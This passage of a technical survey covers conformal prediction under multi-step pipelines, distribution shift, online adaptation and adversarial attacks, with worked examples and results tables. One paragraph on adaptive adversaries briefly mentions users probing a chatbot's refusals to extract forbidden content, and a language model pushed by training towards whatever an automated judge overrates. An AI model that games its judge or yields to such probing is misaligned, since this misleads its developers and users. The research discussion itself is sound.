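| How the planner allocates risk | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Fixed equal shares, as in Lindemann and colleagues | 17.05 |
| Unused risk recovered and shared equally | 15.13 |
| The same, but with iterative allocation for the first plan | 5.06 |
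| Unused risk recovered, with iterative allocation at every step | 2.89 |

Recovering unused risk reduced the cost by only 11%. Allocating risk better in the first plan, before there was any feedback, reduced it the most. Feedback mattered more on real pedestrian tracks from the Stanford Drone Dataset, where it reduced the cost by 21–26% on its own and by 46–51% together with iterative allocation.

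The safety proof seems to have a gap. It applies the conformal guarantee as if each step's risk level were fixed in advance, but the iterative procedure chooses the levels using the same trajectories that determine the tubes. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla identified the same problem for analysts who pick a coverage level after seeing the data. The effect may be small in practice. The collision rate stayed within the limit for all three vehicle models at all four risk levels, with 1,000 simulations of each combination.

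### When errors fall on the same cases

The union bound allows for the worst case, in which no two steps ever fail in the same run. Real errors often overlap, because a case that is hard at one step tends to be hard at the next. For two steps with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that a run contains a miss is exactly

p₁ + p₂ − q,

where q is the chance that both steps miss. With miss rates of 5%, independent errors give 9.75%, just below the union bound of 10%. If the correlation between misses is 0.3, q rises from 0.25% to about 1.7% and the total falls to 8.3%. Correlation helps here because one miss is enough to spoil a run. If the second step were a backup that only had to work when the first failed, the same correlation would make a total failure almost seven times as likely.

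Li measured this overlap in a pipeline of language models that handles network security. The first stage classifies traffic, for example as a denial-of-service attack, and the second identifies the variant of the attack. Li tested six open models on two datasets with a 90% coverage target for the whole run, so each stage was allowed a 5% miss rate. On average, 92.7% of runs contained no miss. On one dataset, the two stages' misses were almost uncorrelated, and 8.7–10.6% of runs contained a miss. On the other, the average correlation was 0.58, and 3.8–6.6% of runs contained a miss.

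On the second dataset, correlated errors account for only about 2 of the 5 percentage points of slack. The other 3 came from stages that missed less often than they were allowed to. The two stages' miss rates added up to about 6.8% on average, below the allowed 10%, and overlap between their misses brought the total down to 4.8%.

Li's first version of the experiment found an average correlation of 0.78 across both datasets, compared with 0.30 in the corrected version. But the second label in the first version was just the first label renamed, so the stages could hardly fail separately. In the corrected version, using different models for the two stages barely changed the correlation, while shuffling the cases between stages removed it. The errors are therefore probably correlated because some inputs are hard for every model, and buying the second stage from another vendor wouldn't make them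 independent.

An operator has to measure the overlap to get a tighter bound from it. If both stages' true labels are available for a sample of runs, the operator can count the runs with any miss and compute an upper confidence bound. This bound averaged 8.6% with 1,376 or 3,500 test runs, depending on the dataset, but 12.4% with only 109 or 397, which is worse than the 10% that the union bound gives without measuring the overlap. Combining separate audits of the stages with a measure of their overlap gave 9.9% even with the larger samples, an improvement that hardly justified the extra work.

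With three or more steps, the miss rates of individual steps and pairs aren't enough to determine the chance of a miss somewhere in the run. In Li's example, each of three steps misses half the time and each pair misses together 27% of the time, but the chance of at least one miss could be 73% or 96%. Subtracting every pairwise overlap from the union bound is also wrong, because the result can be too low. If three steps always miss on the same 5% of runs, their miss rates sum to 15%, and subtracting all three overlaps gives zero. Subtracting only two overlaps, enough to link the three steps in a chain, gives the correct 5%, and for other patterns of error it still gives a valid upper bound.

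When one team controls the whole pipeline, Li recommends PASC, which scores each case by its highest score across all the stages. This is the largest-error repair applied to stages instead of time steps. Li's own certificates are for pipelines whose owners can't recalibrate the stages together.

Li's best results came from a method without the guarantee, which ran the second stage only for the first stage's most likely label instead of for every label in the first stage's set. In 94.3% of runs, that label was right and the second stage's set contained the true variant, compared with 92.7% coverage for the guaranteed method. The most likely label was sometimes right even when its probability was too low for the first stage's set to include it. The first stage's sets almost always contained one label or none. Their advantage was the guarantee and a visible warning when a set was empty.

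### Can a prediction set work as a belief?

Another way to handle many steps is to stop passing prediction sets between them. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a conformal set is a certificate about a procedure, and that such sets can't be updated or combined the way probabilities can.

Suppose the courier's interval is 28 to 52 minutes and the parcel still hasn't arrived after 45. A dispatcher with a full probability distribution can update the forecast. If there was originally a 15% chance of arrival between 45 and 52 minutes and a 5% chance of a later arrival, the chance of arrival by minute 52 is now 15/20, or 75%. The interval and its 90% coverage don't determine this chance, which could be close to zero if almost every parcel still out after 45 minutes takes more than 52.

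The formal argument starts with the case where there are no inputs. A conformal guarantee then means that the next observation is equally likely to have any rank among those seen so far. Datta and colleagues prove that no ordinary probability model for an infinite exchangeable sequence can make all ranks equally likely at every stage, given the values already observed. Someone who nevertheless treats these rank probabilities as beliefs would accept a series of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss.

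They also show that a conformal set can change even when the case stays the same. Suppose errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes on city routes and between 0 and 40 minutes on rural ones. If half the calibration deliveries are rural, the 90% threshold is about 32 minutes. If a tenth are rural, the threshold is just under 10 minutes. A city delivery gets a much wider interval with the first calibration set, even though city traffic is the same in both.

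Their practical advice is to carry a probability model through the pipeline, update that, and apply conformal calibration only to the final output.

The argument about bets is sound, but it applies only to someone who reads conformal coverage as a probability given the data already seen, which the marginal guarantee does not provide. The firm in the city routes example can also avoid the problem by calibrating city and rural deliveries separately. The probability model avoids the problem only if it is correctly specified, an assumption that conformal prediction was designed to do without. If the model is wrong, a planner that updates it for twenty steps may still hit someone, even though its probabilities are coherent.

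Conformal guarantees can be combined using the union bound, though the resulting guarantee is loose. Li's pipeline does this in practice by running the second stage for every label in the first stage's set. However, the sets can't incorporate new information. For the late parcel, the firm would have to recalibrate using past deliveries that were also still out after 45 minutes.

The advice to calibrate at the end is sounder than the argument for it. The largest-error repair also calibrates the finished product instead of its parts, and the final guarantee holds even if the probability model is poor. However, the team must freeze everything upstream before calibrating. The advice is also easier to follow for a pipeline that produces one answer than for a robot, which has to act long before the run is over. A tube calibrated over whole runs has 90% coverage on average, but its coverage could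 be far lower in runs where, say, a pedestrian hesitates at step three.

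## Distribution shift from outside the system

A prediction system can lose coverage because the world changes, even if the system has no influence on the change. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give an example from the 2020 US presidential election. They used counties in the Eastern time zone to build ordinary 90% conformal intervals for the change in the Democratic vote in counties elsewhere in the country. The intervals contained the true value in only 74.3% of those other counties.

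### How much coverage a shift can remove

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a conformal predictor has coverage of at least 1−α on the old distribution, its coverage on the new one is at least

1 − α − d,

where d is the total variation distance between the two. A distance of 0.05 therefore leaves at least 85% of a promised 90%.

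*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a one-step proof. For any given threshold, "the set contains the true outcome" is an event, so the shift can't change its probability by more than d. Averaging over calibration samples then gives the bound. Coverage falls by the full 5 points only if the shift moves 5% of the probability from cases the sets cover to cases they miss. If the new cases are easier, coverage rises.

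The bound is less reassuring for stricter targets. With 99% target coverage, a distance of 0.05 allows the miss rate to rise from 1% to 6%. Small shifts also add up over long runs. Suppose a robot's run has twenty independent steps, and each step now has a 5% chance of being a kind that never occurred during calibration. The distance between old and new runs is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, so trajectory-level coverage could fall from 90% to about 26%.

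A shift affects coverage only if it changes the distribution of the scores. If the courier firm moves to another city and its forecast errors keep the same distribution, coverage stays at 90%, even though none of the addresses are the same.

To use the bound, the firm has to know the distance, which Correia and Louizos call impractical to estimate without knowing the two densities. They instead use unlabelled new cases to bound the coverage loss averaged over all values of α. A classifier has a score for every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. This range is often wide, which makes the bound loose, but they can still use the bound to weight the calibration cases in a way that reduces the coverage loss.

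### Reweighting when only the inputs change

Covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same, is the easiest shift to repair. In the earlier example with evenly spread errors of up to 10 minutes on city routes and up to 40 on rural ones, the 90% threshold was about 9.7 minutes when a tenth of the calibration deliveries were rural. If a rival then closes its rural depots and half of the firm's deliveries become rural, the old threshold still covers 97% of city deliveries but only 24% of rural ones, so overall coverage drops to 61%. The total variation distance is 0.4, so the general bound guarantees only 50%.

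*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each calibration case by a likelihood ratio, which is how common its input is now relative to before. Rural deliveries get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and city deliveries get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The new threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration cases scoring at or below it hold at least 1−α of the total weight, including the new case's own weight. With plenty of data, this threshold is about 32 minutes, which covers all city deliveries and 80% of rural ones, bringing overall coverage back to 90%.

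*JAWS* (2022) sets out the conditions for reweighting. First, the distribution of outcomes for each input must not have changed. The Christmas rush violates this because the same route takes longer, and reweighting routes cannot correct for that. Second, every kind of input that occurs now must have been possible during calibration, and in practice reasonably common. If only one of the firm's 99 calibration deliveries was rural and half of new ones are, a new rural delivery gets a third of the total weight, and no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage.

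Third, the weights must be the true likelihood ratios. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated them from unlabelled new inputs and still got correct coverage, but their example had few input variables, and the ratio is much harder to estimate for images. Barber and colleagues point out that a wrong ratio can void the guarantee even if nothing has shifted. The method also assumes that the new distribution doesn't depend on the data already collected. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this case with shifts that a system causes through its own choices.

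### Favouring recent or similar cases

Barber and colleagues' own method requires no knowledge of what kind of shift has occurred. The firm assigns each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1 without looking at the data, gives the new case a weight of 1, and computes the weighted threshold as before. The weights can favour recent deliveries or, in the election example, counties with similar populations. If the cases are independent, coverage is at least

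1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is case i's share of the total weight and dᵢ is the total variation distance between its distribution and the new case's. The factor of 2 arises because the proof swaps an old case with the new one, which changes the distribution in two places. If the data turn out to be exchangeable, the weights cost nothing in coverage.

Suppose conditions drift gradually, so that the distance grows by 0.0001 with each delivery. If each delivery gets 0.99 times the weight of the next one, the loss of coverage is at most 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or 2 percentage points. With equal weights on the last 2,000 deliveries, the average distance is 0.1 and the bound is 20 points. After a sudden change, the loss of coverage under the weighted method is at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of deliveries since the change. This bound is 37 points after 100 deliveries and 5 points after 300.

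The weights can also shrink too quickly. If they shrink by a factor of 0.9 instead, the total weight of all past deliveries is below 9. The new delivery has a weight of 1, which is more than a tenth of the total, so at α = 0.1 every interval is infinite.

The researchers tested the method on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, predicting how much power two states transferred between them. Ordinary conformal intervals had 85.2% coverage against a target of 90%. Weighting recent cases more heavily raised coverage to 89.0% but made the intervals about 7% wider. Using these weights to fit the prediction model as well gave 89.3% coverage, with intervals 7% narrower than the ordinary ones. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove the drift, ordinary intervals had 89.9% coverage, so the drift had caused the original shortfall. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas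 and colleagues, 2023) extends the same weighting to control losses other than miscoverage.

### Adding a margin

Someone who doesn't know how the data will change may still be willing to assume that the change will be small. If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most r, aiming for coverage of 1−α+r on the old data guarantees coverage of at least 1−α on the new data. With 99 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the courier firm would use the 95th smallest score as its threshold instead of the 90th. If r is 0.1 or more, this method gives no finite threshold.

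Other versions measure the shift with different distances. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) reweights the inputs and adds a margin only for changes in how the outcomes depend on the inputs. This avoids adding a margin for changes in the inputs that the analyst can already correct.

All these margins depend on r, which is hard to choose. No one can tell from old data how different the future will be, and a margin large enough for every plausible future may rule out every path a robot could take. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the margin small by generating calibration data that resemble the current conditions.

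Their method assumes that the shift depends on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. A diffusion model, the kind of generative model often used for images, learns how forecast errors vary with this quantity. The robot then works as follows:

1. It measures the current conditions.
2. The diffusion model generates synthetic forecast errors for those conditions.
3. The robot computes a conformal threshold from the largest scaled error in each synthetic run, as in the trajectory methods above.
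4. It adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors.
5. It plans a path that avoids the resulting regions, and replans at every step.

If the margin is large enough and the planner can always find a path, the whole run is safe with the promised probability. The generator can be inaccurate, provided the size of its error is known. Rahaman and colleagues estimate this error from a few real runs, or from a formula based on the model's error on held-out data. For conditions without real data, they use runs from the most similar conditions. These estimates can be too low, and the theorem doesn't account for that.

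The method was tested in a crowd simulator, where a vehicle had to pass two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. The diffusion model was trained on five environments and tested on those and five others, with a coverage target of 90%. When the vehicle followed its first plan without correction, calibration on fixed old data led to frequent safety violations, and calibration on synthetic data without a margin also led to violations. With a margin, safety was near-perfect and coverage met the target in all ten environments. Replanning reduced collisions even for the methods whose coverage had deteriorated, so a good safety record doesn't show that the prediction regions were valid.

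Four of the five unseen environments lay between two that the diffusion model had trained on, so the test was fairly easy. Planning may also be too slow, since each step took up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, while the simulated vehicle moved in steps of an eighth of a second.

### Why each class needs new labels

A repair can restore average coverage while leaving a rare disease badly covered. Each class can be given its own threshold to address this, but thresholds set before a shift may be wrong after it. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that if the shift can take any form, old labelled data and unlimited new unlabelled data are not enough to find useful thresholds for each class.

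Suppose a hospital gets a new scanner that produces some sharp images and some blurry ones. Every pneumonia patient might have a sharp image, or many might have blurry images to which the classifier assigns a low probability of pneumonia. The old labelled data and the new images are the same in both cases, so without new labels any method must treat the two cases alike. To cover pneumonia in the second case, it has to include pneumonia in the prediction sets for many blurry images. Those inclusions are useless in the first case, because no patient with a blurry image has pneumonia.

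The word "useful" is necessary here because returning every diagnosis for every patient still covers every class. The theorem also does not rule out corrections that assume a particular kind of shift. For example, if diseases have become more or less common but each disease looks the same on the scans, the old class thresholds remain valid.

Otherwise the hospital has to label new cases. Han and colleagues set each class's threshold at one of the scores from its newly labelled cases, choosing a score high enough that all the thresholds are valid with a chosen confidence. Even the highest of m scores falls below the class's 90th percentile with probability 0.9ᵐ, so each class needs enough cases to make this probability very small. For 95% confidence, their procedure needs 49 labelled cases per class to return finite thresholds for four diagnoses, and 74 per class for 60 classes. If one disease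 affects 1% of patients, finding 49 cases means labelling about 4,900 patients.

The number of labels per class needed for accurate thresholds grows as (log K)/ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method with a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this growth rate in the worst case.

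They also measured how badly class coverage fails in practice. These results have a 90% target and use thresholds from old data, either one for all classes or one for each:

| Shift | Overall coverage, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Average set size, one → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by new people (60 classes) | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
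| Actions from another dataset (5 classes) | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Corrupted photographs (100 classes) | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs (65 classes) | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs (345 classes) | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

In the clip art case, the sets missed one class about four times in five, even though they would seem too cautious judging by the overall figure alone. Separate thresholds helped a great deal in that case but hardly at all when the dataset changed, and nobody could have predicted from the old thresholds whether separate ones would help.

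### Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive

Many systems learn the true outcome soon after each prediction, and they can use it to correct themselves. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which widens the next set after a miss and narrows it after a success. The original version adjusts the target level. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that adjusts the threshold q directly:

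qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α).

Here eₜ is 1 if the set at time t missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. If η is 1 minute and α is 0.1, the courier's threshold rises by 0.9 minutes after a miss and falls by 0.1 after a success. It stays level on average if there are nine successes for every miss.

Suppose scores lie between 0 and B and the first threshold does too. Then, for any sequence of data whatsoever,

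|average miss rate over T rounds − α| ≤ (B + η)/(ηT).

To prove this, we sum the updates, which shows that the total change in the threshold is η times the sum of (eₜ − α). The threshold can't drift far, because when it is above B the set contains everything and the next step must be down, and when it is below 0 the set is empty and the next step must be up. The total change is therefore at most B + η, and dividing by ηT gives the bound.

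If delivery errors never exceed 120 minutes and the step size η is 1 minute, the average miss rate after 10,000 deliveries is within 1.2 percentage points of 10%. Increasing η to 10 minutes narrows this margin to 0.13 points, but the threshold then rises by 9 minutes after every miss.

The proof makes no assumption about how the data arise, so the bound holds even if someone chooses the outcomes to make the method fail. But the method guarantees only long-run coverage, the fraction of cases covered over a long sequence. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee for use when the shift is arbitrary and unknown.

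### What a long-run average leaves open

A firm could have 90% long-run coverage without looking at any data by returning every possible delivery time for nine of every ten deliveries and an empty set for the tenth. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, cite this kind of vacuous solution as a reason to measure something other than long-run coverage.

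Even a method that learns from the data can concentrate its misses on the dangerous cases. Suppose the courier's threshold has settled at 5 minutes in calm weather, with η = 1 minute, when a storm makes every forecast wrong by 30 minutes. The threshold rises by 0.9 minutes per miss, so the intervals miss 28 deliveries in a row before they are wide enough. If the storm then ends, the threshold takes about 250 deliveries to come back down, leaving the intervals needlessly wide in the meantime. The average miss rate over the episode is almost exactly 10%. A robot could likewise make all 28 misses as it enters a crowd, where they can injure people, and then bring its average back to about 10% with 250 overly cautious steps in an empty corridor.

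ACI is a form of online gradient descent, a standard learning algorithm, so one might hope that low external regret relative to the best fixed threshold would give better guarantees. The loss here is the pinball loss. With a 90% target, it adds 0.9 for each minute by which the threshold is too low and 0.1 for each minute by which it is too high.

*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that low external regret doesn't ensure coverage when the data are arbitrary. For example, suppose the errors alternate between 10 and 30 minutes, and an algorithm sets thresholds of 9.9 and 29.9 to match. Its average loss is 0.09, compared with 1.0 for the best fixed threshold of 30, but every error exceeds its threshold. Low external regret does ensure coverage if the data are independent draws from one distribution and the algorithm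 ignores the inputs when setting its threshold.

Swap regret, the stronger standard discussed earlier for calibrated probabilities, works better. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, no swap regret is equivalent to correct coverage among the rounds that use each threshold. This rules out the firm that alternates between sets that include everything and sets that include nothing, because its coverage is 100% with one threshold and zero with the other.

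They also extend ACI to groups that the user names in advance, which may overlap. The algorithm keeps one number for each group and adds the numbers for the groups that a case belongs to. A firm can therefore protect storm deliveries specifically, as long as it knows about the storm before making the prediction. For general groups, they prove that the cumulative coverage error grows no faster than √T. Ignoring constants, that allows an error of 10 percentage points in a group with 1,000 of 10,000 deliveries. The error was much smaller in their experiments, and the method reached its targets faster than an earlier algorithm for groups.

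### The cost of a very accurate average

Controlling average coverage too tightly makes individual predictions worse. Suppose the data are independent draws from one distribution, and an ideal predictor has exactly 90% coverage every time. Over 10,000 predictions, its number of misses has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30. An algorithm that must always stay within five misses of the mean has to keep widening some sets to prevent misses and shrinking others to cause them.

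Gui and colleagues work out the price. They require the average miss rate to be within κT^(−β) of α after every number of rounds T, on every possible sequence, where κ is a constant and a larger β is stricter. They then ask how well such an algorithm does if the data turn out to be well behaved. For each round, they take the gap between 90% and the actual chance of coverage given the past data, and they add up these gaps. The smallest total that an algorithm can guarantee is of order

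T^max(1/2, β).

Split conformal prediction achieves a total of order √T without any constraint. Requiring long-run coverage therefore doesn't change the order of the total for β up to 1/2, which is also the rate at which chance fluctuations shrink. For larger β, the constraint determines the total. ACI with a fixed step has β = 1, so its coverage keeps oscillating however much data it receives.

Shrinking the steps over time helps ACI, but at β = 1/2 its total gap is still of order T^(3/4), compared with √T for the best method. With constants set to 1, the average gap over 10,000 rounds is 10 percentage points for ACI and 1 percentage point for the best method. That method uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the running average is about to break the limit.

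Liang, Ren and Chen measure regret by the same sum of gaps, but for data that change over time. The method that randomly returns everything 90% of the time and nothing otherwise has an average gap of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 per round, which never shrinks. Their algorithm, DriftOCP, checks recent scores for signs of drift and updates its calibration set when it finds them. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is as low as any method can guarantee, for both sudden changes and gradual drift. The distribution may change in ways nobody anticipated, but the cases must be independent of each other. This is a real restriction for a robot watching the same pedestrian from one moment to the next, because successive observations are related.

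### Adjusting the decision directly

A prediction set can be wrong about something that doesn't affect the decision. If a robot misjudges a pedestrian on the far side of a square, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) enlarges all its sets, and the robot may stop unnecessarily. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the decision directly, without constructing a prediction set.

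Let λ be a dial that makes decisions more aggressive as it rises, such as the speed of a conveyor belt. After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and sets

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the target for the average loss. A loss above the target makes the next decision more cautious.

The guarantee requires the decisions to be "eventually safe". This means that there is some setting λ_safe and some number of steps K such that, if the dial stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever happens in the world. Allowing K steps makes room for a robot that can't brake instantly. Provided that the dial doesn't start too far below λ_safe, the average loss after t steps, for t of at least K, is at most

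ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K]/t.

The proof resembles the one for ACI. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss can exceed ε only to the extent that the dial has fallen. Once the dial has been in the safe range for K steps, the losses over those steps are low enough that it can't fall further during them, so it never drops more than Kη below λ_safe. If the belt starts at a speed of 0.5, λ_safe is 0, η is 0.1, K is 1 and ε is 5%, the average loss after 1,000 steps is at most 5.6%.

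A system that outputs prediction sets always has a safe setting, because it can return every possible outcome, but a system that makes physical decisions may not. A car on a motorway may have no manoeuvre that is safe whatever the other drivers do, and standing still isn't always safe. In Lekeufack and colleagues' own experiments, a robot using ACI sometimes stopped because its prediction sets had become too large, and pedestrians walked into it.

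In one simulation, a robot picked items off a conveyor belt, and the chance of a failed grasp was 0.2 times the belt's speed. The right speed for the 5% failure limit was therefore 0.25, but the controller wasn't given this number. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, the controller kept average failures within the limit and did as well as a rule given the right speed from the start. Two standard trial-and-error algorithms exceeded the limit.

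A second simulation covered five years of hourly stock trading, with an annual loss limit of 25%. The controller stayed within the limit even when its forecasts were slightly worse than useless. However, the loss counted only losing trades, and the theorem gives no guarantee about gains.

The third experiment used recorded pedestrian tracks from the Stanford Drone Dataset. The dial controlled how strongly the planner avoided people, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. These are some of the results for one crowded scene:

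| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Average distance to nearest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | Yes | 4.1 m |
| Avoids ACI prediction sets (fastest version) | 24.7 s | Yes | 4.8 m |
| Conformal controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 3.3 m |
| Conformal controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 3.6 m |
| Always very cautious | Never arrived | No | 6.3 m |

With a large enough step size, the controller was safer and faster than the planner that used prediction sets. But the comparison used a single scene with one starting point and one goal, and the collisions had little to do with the quantity the theorem controls. All three planners that hit someone kept an average distance well above 2 metres.

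## Adversaries who adapt to the predictor

An adversary seeks out the deliveries that the courier firm predicts worst, whereas a storm can ruin the firm's forecasts without targeting those deliveries. How much of a guarantee still holds depends on what the adversary controls. A seller who understates a parcel's weight can change an ordinary case only slightly, but someone trying to get forbidden content out of a chatbot can type anything and can study earlier refusals first. Training can have the same effect even if nobody means harm. If developers reward a language model for scoring well with an automated judge, thousands of small updates push the model towards whatever the judge overrates.

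### Small changes to an ordinary case

Suppose a test case is exchangeable with the calibration cases until an attacker alters its input within a fixed budget. Let q be the conformal threshold computed from unaltered calibration cases, and suppose no allowed change can raise any outcome's score by more than M. By the ordinary conformal guarantee, the true outcome's score before the change is at most q with probability at least 1−α. Whenever that holds, its score after the change is at most q + M. The set of all outcomes with scores up to q + M therefore contains the true outcome with probability at least 1−α.

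If understating the weight can move a delivery forecast by at most 3 minutes, the courier raises its threshold from 12 minutes to 15. A seller who moves the forecast from 40 to 43 then gets an interval from 28 to 58, which includes the interval from 28 to 52 that the honest weight would have given. Because the 3-minute bound holds for every allowed change, the guarantee holds even if the seller knows the model, the threshold and the true delivery time. But the calibration data must be clean, and the delivery must have been an ordinary one before the seller understated the weight.

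The firm could also keep its 12-minute threshold and work out how much coverage an attack could remove. Any delivery with an honest error of at most 9 minutes stays covered whatever the seller does. If 82% of deliveries in a fresh sample meet that condition, coverage under attack is at least 82%, less an allowance for sampling error. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) give a version of this audit that holds for all budgets at once. They point out that two earlier papers got a similar bound wrong by computing it from the same cases used for calibration.

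### Finding the margin

Finding M is the hard part for a neural network. A tiny change to an image can completely change an ordinary network's output, and computing the exact worst case is usually infeasible.

Massena and colleagues use networks designed to be Lipschitz with a known constant L, which means that changing the input by ε changes the output by at most L·ε. If the formula that turns outputs into scores has constant K, the score changes by at most M = L·K·ε. Their networks have L = 1, and their score has K = 1/(4T), where the user chooses T. With T = 0.1 and a budget of ε = 0.02, M is 0.05 on a score that runs from 0 to 1. This method takes almost no extra computing time, but it requires a specially trained network, and its guarantee covers only budgets on the total (Euclidean) size of the change.

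Randomised smoothing works with any network. The user adds random noise to every input, so that an image and its altered version lead to overlapping distributions of noisy images. Most smoothing methods average over many noisy copies. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and coverage without an attack is c, then coverage after a change of size r is at least

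Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the user has to calibrate for 96.3% coverage to be sure of 90% under attack. The formula applies to each case separately, but it is convex in c, so the bound also holds for coverage averaged over cases. The guarantee requires fresh noise that the attacker can't predict. If the attacker knows the noise in advance, coverage can fail.

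These are results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, with a 90% target:

| Method | Budget (total change) | Average set size | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | 0.02 | 111 | 97.4% |
| Older smoothing method (CAS), 1,024 noisy copies | 0.02 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Smoothing, one noisy copy | 0.06 | 14 | 92.1% |
| Smoothing, one noisy copy | 0.25 | 34 | 96.4% |
| Smoothing, one noisy copy | 0.50 | 98 | 98.9% |
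| Smoothing, one noisy copy | 1.00 | 1,000 | 100% |

The first two rows come from Massena and colleagues and the rest from Zargarbashi and colleagues, who used different networks, which may explain some of the difference. Still, smoothing with one copy gives much smaller sets at three times the budget. With a large image model, it also processed 5,000 images in under three minutes, while a comparable method with 128 copies per image took almost six hours. However, its set for a given image varies more between draws of the noise.

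The sets also become useless suddenly as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten possible labels, the average set had 5.3 labels at a budget of 0.5 and all ten at 0.75. The larger budget requires calibrating for 99.7% coverage, which takes about 370 cases, but the researchers used only about 200.

### Calibrating on attacked data

Attacking the calibration cases too takes less computation. If the real attacker uses the same procedure at the same strength, the attacked calibration and test cases are exchangeable and the ordinary guarantee applies. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) tested what happens when the strengths differ. They measured strength by the largest change to any single pixel value, in units of 1/255. Each row below shows an image model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs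 attacked at a different strength. They calibrated every model at strength 8 with a 90% target.

| Strength in training | Coverage, test at 2 | Coverage, test at 8 | Coverage, test at 14 | Average set size, test at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

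Training on attacked images makes the sets far smaller. With ordinary training, the sets have 90% coverage mainly because they contain eight of the ten labels. The models in the last two rows have the smallest sets, but their coverage falls to about 70% under an attack weaker than the one used in calibration. Qian and Xing's theory predicts the opposite, that coverage falls as the test attack gets stronger. Coverage probably fell here because these models had learned to use traces that the attack leaves in an image, and a weaker attack leaves fainter traces.

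This method protects against a particular attack rather than every change within a budget, as a margin does, but it can handle much larger changes. Changing each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, which is more than twice the budget at which the smoothed sets contained every label.

### Attacks that only make the sets bigger

An attacker can do harm without making the prediction set miss the true label. In the earlier X-ray example, a doctor whose prediction set is {pneumonia} prescribes antibiotics, with a guaranteed utility of 10. If an attacker alters the image so that all four labels look plausible, the max-min rule switches to more testing, with a guaranteed utility of 4. The set still contains pneumonia and the certificate is still valid, but the patient goes without treatment. An attacker could likewise stop a robot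 by making every path look dangerous.

Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack that maximizes set size without knowing the defender's α. They attacked both the calibration and the test images, so coverage should stay near 90%, and it did. These are average set sizes on CIFAR-10 for networks with different kinds of adversarial training, meaning training on attacked images:

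| Adversarial training method | Unaltered images | Under the set-size attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| PGD | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| TRADES | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| MART | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Training against the set-size attack | 1.2 | 3.1 |

An operator who monitored only coverage would not notice the attack. A standard attack designed to cause wrong answers raised the first network's average set size to 7.1, almost as much as the set-size attack did. Training against the set-size attack helped, but the sets still more than doubled. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the sets produced with Bao and colleagues' own defence grew from 8.4 labels to 32.

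A robust threshold can't solve this problem, since it works by making sets bigger. The decision maker needs either a limit on set size as well as a coverage guarantee, or a default action that is acceptable when the set is too large to be useful.

### When the attacker chooses the case

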